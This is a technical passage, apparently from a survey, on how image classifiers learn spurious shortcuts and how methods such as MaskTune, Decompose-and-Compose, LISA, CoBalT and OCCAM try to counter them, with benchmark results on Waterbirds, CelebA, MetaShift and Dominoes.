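Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues describe MaskTune as assuming that the highest-scoring pixels are spurious. Taghanaki and colleagues, who introduced MaskTune, make the weaker claim that it hides the clues the network found first, "whether they are spurious or not". They expect a network that uses more clues to cope better when some are missing. Still, how well MaskTune works against a shortcut depends on where the mask falls. If the mask covers the bird, the extra epoch trains the network to recognize waterbirds by the water.

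### Which part ERM networks use

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues checked where the high scores fall by sorting the training images of two datasets into four bands by loss and averaging the map's scores over the core and spurious pixels in each band. The bird scored higher than the background on Waterbirds, but the spurious digit scored higher than the vehicle on Dominoes. Both differences were larger in the bands with lower loss.

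They attribute the difference to how easily each part predicts the label across the whole dataset. Correlation strength alone cannot explain it, since the correlation is stronger in Waterbirds (95%) than in Dominoes (90%). Simplicity bias is a better explanation, because the digits in Dominoes are easier to learn than the vehicles.

The background can still mislead a network that gives the bird a high score. The same kind of network had a worst-group accuracy of only 70.8% on Waterbirds. The averaging may partly explain how both can be true. The reported scores are averages per pixel, but the class score is a sum over cells, so a large background with weak scores can outweigh a small bird with strong ones. For example, one pair of scores that Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report for Waterbirds is 0.79 for the bird and 0.30 for the background. If the bird filled a fifth of the picture,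 its total would be 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.16, against 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for the background.

The balance also varies within a dataset. In Dominoes, some of the printed scores are 0.88 for the digit and 0.12 for the vehicle, and others are the reverse. At the other extreme, one Waterbirds image has nearly equal scores of 0.32 for the bird and 0.28 for the background. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore split only images with a low loss, where the pattern is most consistent and the regions that drive the prediction at least lead to a correct one.

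MaskTune's results do not fit the simple explanation that it fails because it hides the wrong part of the image. If only the mask's position mattered, MaskTune should do best on Dominoes, where it would hide the digit. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues instead measured a worst-group accuracy of 65.8% there, below ERM's 72.8%, while Taghanaki and colleagues had measured a gain on Waterbirds. Because the mask is limited to a fifth of the image, it may leave enough of the digit to read on Dominoes and enough of the bird to recognize on Waterbirds, but neither group tested this.

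### Adaptive masking

Decompose-and-Compose replaces MaskTune's fixed threshold with a cut that depends on the image. The idea is to hide the picture bit by bit, starting with the pixels that matter least, and to stop just before the network loses what it needs:

1. Rank the pixels of the image by their attribution scores.
2. Hide the lowest-scoring share p of the pixels, for p = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on.
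3. Feed each masked version to the ERM network and record its loss on the correct label.
4. Find the elbow of the resulting curve, the point where a nearly flat line turns sharply upward. Hide that share of the pixels and keep the rest.

To find the elbow, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues use an algorithm called Kneedle. It smooths the curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and looks for the point farthest below the straight line between the curve's two ends. Suppose that an image of a gull gives the following losses (the numbers are invented, and the example skips the smoothing):

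| Share hidden (p) | Loss | Rescaled p | Rescaled loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.075 | **0.675** |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference is largest at p = 0.6. The algorithm accepts a peak as an elbow only if the difference then drops by at least the average spacing of the rescaled points times a sensitivity setting. This setting defaults to 1 in kneed, a Python version of Kneedle, according to its *API Reference*. Here the difference has to fall below 0.675 − 0.25 = 0.425, and it falls to zero. The mask therefore hides 60% of the picture and keeps the 40% with the highest scores.

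The published algorithm lists p = 1, a completely hidden image, as the last step, but Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues left it out in practice because it always raises the loss a great deal. In the example, if hiding everything gave a loss of 2.02, the jump in loss from 0.05 to 0.42 would look small on the rescaled axis. The differences would be 0.585 at p = 0.6 and 0.60 at p = 0.8, so the elbow would move to 0.8 and the mask would cut into the gull.

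The coarse steps also make the mask too large for small objects. Both ends of the curve lie on the straight line by construction, so the elbow can normally fall only at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and the mask keeps at least 40% of the picture. For a bird that fills a tenth of the frame, the mask would include a good deal of background.

The procedure improves on the map alone by checking the scores against the network's behaviour. If the map gives low scores to something the network relies on, the loss rises early and the mask keeps more of the picture. However, the procedure does not catch high scores on regions the network never uses. It hides low-scoring pixels first, so those regions stay in the kept part.

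### The causal flag

Adaptive masking divides an image into the part the network relies on, which it keeps, and the rest, which it hides. The kept part should be mostly bird in Waterbirds and mostly digit in Dominoes, but the mask doesn't show whether that part is the core one. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues handle this with a setting they call the *causal flag*, which either treats the kept pixels as the core part or inverts every mask so that the hidden pixels become the core part. They run the whole method both ways and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data.

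The flag matters because each recombined image takes the label of the picture that supplied its supposed core part. With the wrong flag, a landbird on a lake would carry the label "waterbird", and retraining would reinforce the shortcut. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report these validation accuracies:

| Dataset | Original masks, worst group (average) | Inverted masks, worst group (average) |
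|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% (93.1%) | 22.6% (63.2%) |
| MetaShift | 79% (79%) | 45% (60.1%) |
| Dominoes | 19.6% (63.1%) | 89.2% (93.0%) |
| CelebA | 84.6% (91.2%) | 83.9% (90.1%) |

On the first three datasets, the choice is obvious because the two versions differ by 34 to 70 points. These gaps are also good evidence that the masks at least roughly separated core from spurious parts. If both sides had contained the same mixture, inverting the masks would have changed little.

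Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation set. In this table, average accuracy would have led to the same choice every time, but Delzer and Bender point out that validation sets often contain the training set's spurious correlation. On such data, a network that followed only the background could still have a high average accuracy, so the average could favour the wrong flag. Choosing the flag should not take many labelled images, because it is a single yes-or-no choice and the gaps are this large, but the method also uses the labels to tune its other settings.

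On CelebA, the two versions are 0.7 points apart. If the validation set has about as many blond men as the test set (180), the difference is one or two photographs. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues suggest that the map covers only part of the hair, so the inverted mask still contains some of it. Both parts would then contain enough hair to predict the label, and neither would be a clean core part.

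The tie also makes it unclear where the improvement on CelebA comes from. Both versions score far above ERM's 41.7% on the test set, but if the method works equally well with its masks inverted, the masks may contribute little. A near-tie is a warning sign that the map has not separated the parts. For CelebA alone, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues retrained the last layer on data with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. The CelebA shortcut depends heavily on how rare blond hair is, so this balancing may account for much of the gain.

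### Can attribution maps reveal unknown shortcuts?

A more general objection is that attribution maps may not reveal shortcuts reliably. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the mark to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if less than 10%.

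They then computed maps with four gradient-based methods and compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the mark. The scale runs up to 1, and they treat values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. These are the ranges across the four methods for images with the tag:

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
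| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but also when the network didn't use it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). None of the four methods reliably revealed the background blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also simulated someone who does not know about the shortcut and looks only at images without it. When the shortcut was a tag, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 between the maps of spurious and normal networks, which they classify as weak similarity. The maps did differ, but a practitioner has no normal network for comparison and would not know what the difference meant.

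People did no better using the maps. In a study with 200 participants, those who saw maps from SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, gave a dog classifier that relied on a spurious correlation a median rating of 3 out of 5 for deployment, whether or not they knew about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2, knew what to look for and saw scores for named concepts instead of maps.

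These results apply only partly to Decompose-and-Compose. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or its variants, and adaptive masking does not require anyone to recognize a shortcut by eye. Unknown shortcuts are still a problem, because the causal flag is chosen using validation group labels, and someone has to know the spurious feature to assign them. The flag would therefore be chosen without regard to a shortcut nobody had thought of. The failure on blur also matters, since a map that misses the shortcut cannot be used to cut it out.

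Another 2022 evaluation, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, was more favourable and concluded that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also had some success with a planted shortcut, a small patch that came to predict the class "dog". As the patch became more common in training, networks more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. Unlike Grad-CAM, the method traces a prediction to regions of particular training images.

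For classifiers that combine images and text, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports that a planted marker raised the image's share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. When predictions were ranked by how unusual this share was, the ranking separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones with a score of at least 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The method works without knowing what the marker looks like, but only if the shortcut is unusual. In Waterbirds, the misleading feature is in every picture, so reliance on it would look normal.

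*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether attribution shows how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. As a planted shortcut became more common, classifiers used the images' real content less and their accuracy on clean images fell. The paper's own method tracked this decline closely, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. Three variants of an earlier method did not track it reliably on both datasets. Attribution can therefore work, but a method needs testing before anyone relies on its maps.

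All of these experiments used shortcuts that the researchers had planted and could check for. Natural shortcuts are harder to find. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position from image to image, and that maps may not show them in every case even when a network uses them consistently. It therefore summarizes the scores by named image regions across many pictures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that some shortcuts are invisible to people. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan where people see no sign of it, so looking at a map would not help. The paper instead compares attribution patterns statistically across a dataset, but the auditor must first choose an attribute, and the method looks for regions linked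 to it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which sorts maps into recurring spatial patterns, also starts from known sensitive attributes.

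## Recombining image parts and retraining the last layer

Once every training image has a mask, a program can create the kinds of images that a biased training set lacks. Decompose-and-Compose pastes the core part of one image onto the spurious part of another and labels the result according to the core part. It then retrains the last layer of the ERM network on the new images and the original ones.

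### Combining two images

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues go through the training set in batches of 64 images and repeat these steps for each batch:

1. Keep the share q of the images that have the lowest loss.
2. Pair each kept image with a random partner from the kept images that have a different label.
3. Copy the core part of the image onto the spurious part of its partner, and fill any gaps with the mean colour of the batch.
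4. Give the composite the label of the image that supplied the core part.
5. Adjust the last layer to reduce the loss on the original batch plus α times the loss on the composites.

Suppose that the image x_g shows a gull at sea and its partner x_s shows a sparrow in a forest. The masks m_g and m_s are 1 on the pixels of the supposed core part, here the bird, and 0 elsewhere. If b is the mean colour of the batch, the composite is

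$$\hat{x} = m_g \odot x_g + (1-m_g)\odot(1-m_s)\odot x_s + (1-m_g)\odot m_s\, b$$

The composite keeps every gull pixel and takes forest pixels wherever neither mask marks a bird. The mean colour fills any part of the sparrow's area that the gull doesn't cover. Without this fill, parts of both birds would be visible in an image labelled "waterbird". Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues chose the mean so that the filled areas would change the batch's colour statistics as little as possible.

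A row of four grey pixels shows the calculation (the brightness values are invented):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull image | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gull mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparrow image | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sparrow mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Composite | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Pixels 1 and 2 come from the gull, which takes precedence where the two birds overlap. Pixel 3 showed only the sparrow, so it gets the fill colour, which is 0.5 if these two images make up the whole batch. Pixel 4 is forest.

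The amount of new background varies a lot between composites. If both masks keep 40% of their pictures and overlap completely, the forest takes up the remaining 60%. If they do not overlap, 40% of the composite is plain fill and only 20% is forest.

### Why two majority images produce a minority image

A low-loss image usually comes from a majority group, so its background matches its label, as with a gull at sea or a sparrow in a forest. Its partner always has a different label, so the partner's background is typical of the other class. Placing the gull on the sparrow's background gives a waterbird on land, the rarest combination in Waterbirds, and the reverse pairing gives a landbird on water.

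A composite's group depends only on its label and the partner image's background. About 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, so about 95% of the composites would belong to minority groups even if the images were chosen at random. The main benefit of selecting by loss must therefore be better masks, because the ERM network is more likely to rely on irrelevant regions in images on which its loss is high.

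Recombination also provides variety that reweighting cannot. The training set has 56 real pictures of waterbirds on land. Combining the bird from each of the 1,057 pictures of waterbirds on water with the background from each of the 3,498 pictures of landbirds on land would give about 3.7 million more, although they would all reuse the same 1,057 birds. If the training set had no minority examples, the method could still create them, but choosing its settings would require some real ones in the validation set.

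### Retraining only the last layer

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues keep the features of the ERM network fixed, as DFR does, and train the last layer with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell(x,y) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(\hat{x},y)\in M}\ell(\hat{x},y)$$

where B is the original batch and M is the set of composites made from it. Both sums are averages, so the balance between them depends on α and not on the number of composites.

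On Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of the original images and would match it in about 5% of ideal composites. With α = 1, the background would therefore carry no information about the label. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues used α = 10, the top of the range they searched. With ideal composites, the background would then match the label in only 13% of the weighted data, and the best classifier would treat water as evidence against a waterbird.

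The high accuracy of the trained network suggests that no such reversal took place. One possible reason is that the masks are coarse and usually keep at least 40% of the picture, so a mask for a small gull also keeps some of the sea. A composite with both sea and forest is weaker evidence against the shortcut than one with a single background, which would explain why it needs a larger weight.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) estimates how much accuracy the method loses by training only the last layer, using a variant of Waterbirds that has a watermark as a second shortcut. Alavi used the outlines supplied with the bird photographs to replace the backgrounds exactly, and also varied the watermarks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with ERM to 98.2% when the whole network was trained, and to 95.7% when only the last layer was.

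That network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Alavi also trained a smaller network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted shortcuts. Retraining all of this smaller network on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, but retraining only its last layer gave 19.0%, because it had never learned good features for the animals. Decompose-and-Compose also depends on what ERM has already learned, and all of its published results come from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

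### Earlier ways of mixing images

Decompose-and-Compose was not the first method to fight shortcuts by mixing training images. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed LISA, which blends whole images and so needs no masks:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

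The mixing proportion λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The labels mix in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% gull and 30% sparrow counts as 70% waterbird. This kind of blending, called mixup, was already a common way to reduce overfitting. LISA's contribution is its choice of pairs:

- **Same label, different background.** A gull at sea blended with a gull in a forest is still entirely a waterbird, while its background is a mixture of both kinds.
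- **Same background, different label.** A gull at sea blended with a sparrow at sea has water throughout, while its label varies with λ. The background cannot account for that variation, so the network has to use the birds.

The choice of pairs makes a large difference. On Waterbirds, Yao and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM, 56.2% for mixup with random pairs and 89.2% for LISA. However, giving small groups more weight, which uses the same group labels but no blending, reached 88.0%. LISA's advantage over this simpler method was larger on CelebA, at 89.3% against 83.3%.

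LISA can form the pairs only if the background of every training image is known. In Waterbirds, each pair must also include one minority image, since two majority images either share both label and background or differ in both. If label and background were perfectly correlated, there would be no valid pairs. Decompose-and-Compose mainly uses pairs that differ in both, which LISA excludes. It can use them because it cuts the images apart instead of blending them.

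Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, did cut images apart, but for a different purpose. They started from CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, which copes well with unusual pictures but loses some of this ability when further trained on a particular task. Their method tries to preserve it:

1. Compute an attribution map and divide the image into square patches, with high-scoring patches standing for the object and low-scoring ones for its context.
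2. Remove either the object patches or the context patches.
3. Refill the holes with patches from the same positions in one other image, or in several.
4. Show the result to both the original CLIP model and the copy in training, and penalize the copy when its features differ from the original's.

The copy also learns from the intact images with their usual labels. The refilled images have no labels, because removing and refilling part of the image may have damaged the object. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues add that the method cannot determine which of the two parts is the core one. For the refilled images, the copy learns to match the original model's features instead of a label, so it can be only as robust as that model. Decompose-and-Compose does not need a robust model to imitate, but its labels depend on the causal flag, which depends on group labels for the validation set.

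Xiao, Tang and colleagues trained the copy on ImageNet and tested it on five related datasets, which include sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions.

| Training | Average accuracy on the five datasets |
|---|---|
| No further training (original CLIP) | 48.7% |
| Ordinary further training | 44.2% |
| Imitating CLIP's features on intact images | 51.3% |
| Imitation, object patches removed | 51.9% |
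| Imitation, random patches removed and refilled from one image | 52.7% |
| Imitation, object patches removed and refilled from one image | 53.1% |

The full method gained 8.9 points over ordinary training, but 7.1 of those points came from imitation on intact images. Choosing patches with the attribution map was only 0.4 points better than choosing them at random. These results are modest evidence that recombining parts helps and very little evidence that the map contributes, though the experiment had no specific shortcut for the map to highlight. Xiao, Tang and colleagues did not test their method on Waterbirds or similar benchmarks.

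They did check how well their maps located the objects, by comparing the maps with the output of a separate segmentation model. When the removed patches covered 39% of the image, they included 65% of the object, so even a useful map of this kind leaves about a third of the object behind. In Decompose-and-Compose, part of the sparrow could remain in a picture labelled "waterbird".

### Results on four benchmarks

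Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues compared their method, Decompose-and-Compose (DaC), with earlier ones on a ResNet-50. The DaC-C variant uses every correctly classified image instead of the share q with the lowest loss. They ran DFR and MaskTune themselves and took the figures for the other earlier methods from published papers. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) trains a network to represent images of the same class alike even when their spurious features differ.

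| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Dominoes | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 72.8% | 41.7% |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 79.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 64.6% | – | 81.1% |
| CnC | Validation set, for tuning | 88.5% | – | – | 88.8% |
| DaC-C | Validation set, for tuning | 92.6% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% |
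| DaC | Validation set, for tuning | 92.3% | 78.3% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| DFR | Validation set, for tuning and fitting | 92.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 66.0% | – | 88.9% |
| LISA | Training and validation sets | 89.2% | 59.8% | – | 89.3% |

All of these figures are worst-group accuracies. Recombination improved on ERM by 21.5 points on Waterbirds, 17.0 on MetaShift, 16.4 on Dominoes and 40.2 on CelebA. On Waterbirds and Dominoes it came within a point of DFR, which makes more use of group labels. MaskTune is the only method in the table that scored below ERM on Dominoes.

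Average accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 91.6% to 95.3%, although remedies for shortcuts usually lower it. It probably rose because this average counts every test image equally, and half of the test images come from minority groups. Weighting the groups by their shares of the training set would probably have put ERM's average above 95%.

The result on MetaShift is the most surprising, because DaC beat DFR by 5.5 points while using group labels less. In the MetaShift training set, cats appear with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports that the only unfamiliar surroundings in the test images are shelves. Recombination can put a cat on a bench but not on a shelf. It could still help by weakening the link between animals and furniture in general. Balancing the known groups also does this, but with fewer distinct combinations of animal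 and setting.

The MetaShift test images show only one setting, so the worst group is whichever animal the network recognizes less well. The score therefore measures how well a network handles new surroundings more than whether it resists a familiar shortcut. LISA's poor result may also depend on the version of the dataset. It scored 1.5 points below ERM in this comparison, but Yao and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.1 points on a different version.

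Alavi used exact background swaps and retrained the whole network, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% on Waterbirds, only 1.7 points above DaC. The two experiments had different ERM baselines, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that coarse masks like DaC's are good enough when the object and background are as distinct as they are in Waterbirds.

### Choice of settings and training time

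Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues varied α from 0 to 10 on all four datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose quickly up to α = 1, and similar values worked well across the datasets. For the final results, they chose α, q and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Their supplement lists the values:

| Dataset | α | q | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 0.6 | 20 |
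| MetaShift | 6 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Dominoes | 6 | 0.8 | 20 |
| CelebA | 5 | 0.2 | 15 |

The best q varied much more than the best α. A larger q gives more composites but also admits higher-loss images, whose masks are less reliable and more likely to lead to wrong labels. DaC-C avoids choosing q by using all correctly classified images. It did about as well as DaC on Waterbirds and Dominoes, but 2.3 points worse on MetaShift and 5.8 points worse on CelebA. A network that has memorized its training set classifies every training image correctly, so DaC-C uses all of them.

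Alavi tested the effect of wrong labels by pasting in birds of the wrong class while keeping the original labels, the same error that occurs when a mask captures the wrong part. When he varied only the background and left the watermark as a usable shortcut, mislabelling 5% of the composites reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The false labels made the bird a less reliable clue, while the watermark remained as predictive as before. Training tolerated more errors when the composites broke both the background and watermark shortcuts. These figures do not carry over directly to Decompose-and-Compose, which also trains on correctly labelled originals, but they suggest that a few bad masks could greatly reduce worst-group accuracy if a dataset has a shortcut that recombination leaves intact.

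The method is fairly cheap to run. On Waterbirds, with one Nvidia A100 processor and without counting the initial ERM training, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues measured these times:

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| DFR | 4 minutes |
| MaskTune | 6.5 minutes |
| DaC | 18.9 minutes |
| Just Train Twice | 58 minutes |
| CnC | 85 minutes |

The ERM network that produces the masks does not change, so DaC can compute each mask once and store it. But the composites are different in every pass, and each new one has to go through the whole network before the last layer can use it. DFR can compute the features of its small set of images once and reuse them, which probably explains part of the difference in time.

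### The limits of recombination on CelebA

DaC fell well short of DFR on only one dataset, CelebA, where it scored 81.9% against DFR's 88.3%. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues attribute this to hair colour being correlated with baldness, hats and wavy hair, which all affect how much hair is visible. They also report, from looking at the images, that short hair is more common among people who are not blond, but they could not count this because CelebA has no annotation for hair length.

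Recombination cannot break these correlations, because it moves the hair's shape along with its colour. Suppose the method pastes a blond woman's hair around the face of a dark-haired man. The composite is nominally a blond man, but he has a woman's hairstyle, unlike most blond men in the test set. The opposite composite, a woman's face with a man's short dark hair, has the label "not blond". Across such composites, the face no longer predicts the label, but hair length still does. A classifier that uses hair length is therefore biased towards labelling most real blond men "not blond", because their hair is short.

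Alavi's analysis of images with several shortcuts helps to show what happens when a method removes only one of them. In his simplified model, each clue adds a fixed amount to the score for the correct label if it points the right way and subtracts the same amount if it does not. Suppose that a person's blond hair colour contributes 1.0, and that the face and the length of the hair each contribute 1.5 in one direction or the other (the numbers are invented):

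| Person | With both shortcuts | After removing the face shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Blond man with short hair | 1.0 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Blond woman with short hair | 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

A positive total means a correct answer. The man's score improves but remains negative. The woman's changes from positive to negative, because her face had offset the misleading length of her hair. Alavi observed a similar but smaller effect in his Waterbirds variant. Varying only the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

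The 40-point gain over ERM on CelebA also overstates the effect of recombination, because part of it probably comes from balancing the hair colours during retraining. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer on held-out images with balanced hair colours, without recombination or group labels, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.7%.

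If the same step had a similar effect in the experiment by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, it would account for about 32 of the 40 points. This estimate is rough because LaBonte and colleagues used held-out images and their results varied by 2.8 points between runs. But MaskTune's result supports it. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also balanced the hair colours for MaskTune, which reached 79.4%, only 2.5 points below DaC.

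The same objection is weaker for Waterbirds. Class-balanced retraining reached 92.6% there, slightly higher than DaC, but LaBonte and colleagues retrained on half of the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. DaC retrained on the original training images, where the background still matched the label 95% of the time, so most of its improvement must have come from its composites.

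Methods that generate new images with diffusion models, which produce pictures from random noise, have since done better on CelebA. Luo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% for their method, SAGE, which uses no group labels, and 85.8% for *DDB* (2025), which uses group labels to choose its settings.

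## Classifying the object alone with segmentation masks

Masks made from a classifier's own attribution map are coarse, and they follow whatever the classifier relies on. A separate segmentation model can find objects independently of any classifier. If its outlines are accurate, a program can erase everything except the object and classify what remains, which may make it unnecessary to recombine images or retrain anything. The program still has to pick the right object, which has proved to be the harder step.

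### Slots and concepts

Object-centric learning trains a network to represent each object in a scene by a vector of its own, usually without any labels. Researchers call these vectors *slots*. An encoder first divides the picture into patches and turns each patch j into a vector y_j. The slots then compete for the patches. If s_i is the starting vector of slot i, its share of patch j and its final content z_i are

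$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_i^\top y_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k^\top y_j/\tau)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, y_j$$

The first formula compares vectors of unit length. Each patch's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so a patch that goes mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. A lower temperature τ concentrates each patch's shares on fewer slots. In a picture of a gull at sea, the patches of the bird might go mostly to one slot and those of the water to another.

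Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, used slots to decide which training images a classifier should see more often. Their method, CoBalT, has three steps:

1. Train a network with four slots on the images, without labels.
2. Match each slot to the nearest entry in a "concept dictionary", a short list of vectors that the network learns at the same time. An entry comes to stand for something that recurs across images, such as trees or water.
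3. Train an ordinary classifier on a different mix of the same images. To draw each image, pick a concept at random, then a class within that concept, then an image of that class.

The second draw in step 3 favours classes that are rare within the concept. If n_{c,y} images of class y contain concept c, the probability of picking that class is

$$p_{c,y} = \frac{n_{c,y}^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} n_{c,y'}^{-\lambda}}$$

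Suppose that one concept covered exactly the Waterbirds training images with land backgrounds, which show 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. With λ = 1, sampling by the published rule would draw a waterbird 98% of the time. This would reverse the correlation rather than balance the classes, and Arefin and colleagues used an even stronger setting, λ = 2, on Waterbirds. Real concepts don't separate the backgrounds this cleanly, and images are also sampled through concepts for parts of the bird, which may be why the classifier did not learn the opposite shortcut.

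CoBalT needs no group labels, even for deciding when to stop training. With a ResNet-50 and stopping based on average validation accuracy, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Treating each combination of class and concept as a group, and stopping based on accuracy in the worst of these groups, gave 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA. Just Train Twice reached only 40.6% on CelebA when stopping was based on average accuracy.

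On ImageNet-9 images with randomly swapped backgrounds, CoBalT scored 80.3%, only about a point above ERM. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 74.4% when the dictionary had four entries instead of eight. Arefin and colleagues expect the method to help less when concepts, such as a digit and its colour, do not occupy separate regions.

### Segmentation models find objects better than slots do

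A segmentation model learns from pictures with outlined objects and can then outline objects in new pictures without naming them. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu et al., 2025) compared two such models with slot methods on computer-generated scenes of 11 to 23 objects, measuring the overlap between each true object and its best-fitting mask. The average overlap was 29.9% for FT-Dinosaur, the best slot method, even though it had trained on scenes of the same kind. It was 63.8% for High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) and 69.7% for Segment Anything (SAM), neither of which had trained on such scenes.

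The comparison is not quite fair to slot methods, because they learn to group patches without any outlines, while HQES learned from 151,000 outlined images. But someone who only needs masks doesn't have to draw those outlines, because others have already done so.

Slots can also lose information about the objects they represent. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared each FT-Dinosaur slot with a plain average of the patch vectors in the same region. The object's category could be predicted from the average in 61.2% of cases and from the slot in 49.1%. Raising the number of slots from 7 to 144 improved both figures but left a gap of almost nine points. An earlier slot method, DINOSAUR, did not lose this information, so the problem may be how particular methods fill their slots.

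### OCCAM

Rubinstein and colleagues built a classifier around segmentation masks and called it OCCAM, for Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks. It works as follows:

1. HQES proposes masks. A filter drops any mask that covers less than 0.1% of the picture, falls into more than 30 pieces, or touches at least six of eight points along the picture's edge, which suggests background.
2. For each remaining mask, the program paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture to a square around the object and enlarges the crop to full size.
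3. A *foreground detector* gives each crop a score, and the crop with the best score goes forward.
4. An unchanged CLIP model compares that crop with phrases such as "a photo of" followed by a class name. For Waterbirds, it matches the crop to a species, and the species determines whether the answer is "waterbird" or "landbird".

No part of this procedure is trained on the benchmark, so the benchmark's correlation cannot create a shortcut. Any reliance on backgrounds comes from CLIP's earlier training on captioned images.

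The detector comes in two versions. The label-free version runs five CLIP models on every crop and picks the crop with the lowest average entropy:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_y p^y \log p^y$$

Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class, which should happen more often for a crop of a bird than for a crop of a rock. The label-aided version picks the crop for which CLIP's probability of the correct class is highest, so it only works on images whose labels are known.

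The headline results use the label-aided detector. These are the figures for a large CLIP model (ViT-L) with HQES masks:

| Test | Plain CLIP, whole picture | Label-free choice of crop | Label-aided choice of crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

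ImageNet-D consists of generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Even the label-free version does much better than plain CLIP on ImageNet-D and UrbanCars. The gain on Waterbirds is 3.2 points, and masking without the label makes results worse overall on ImageNet-9.

### Why the label-aided figure is too high

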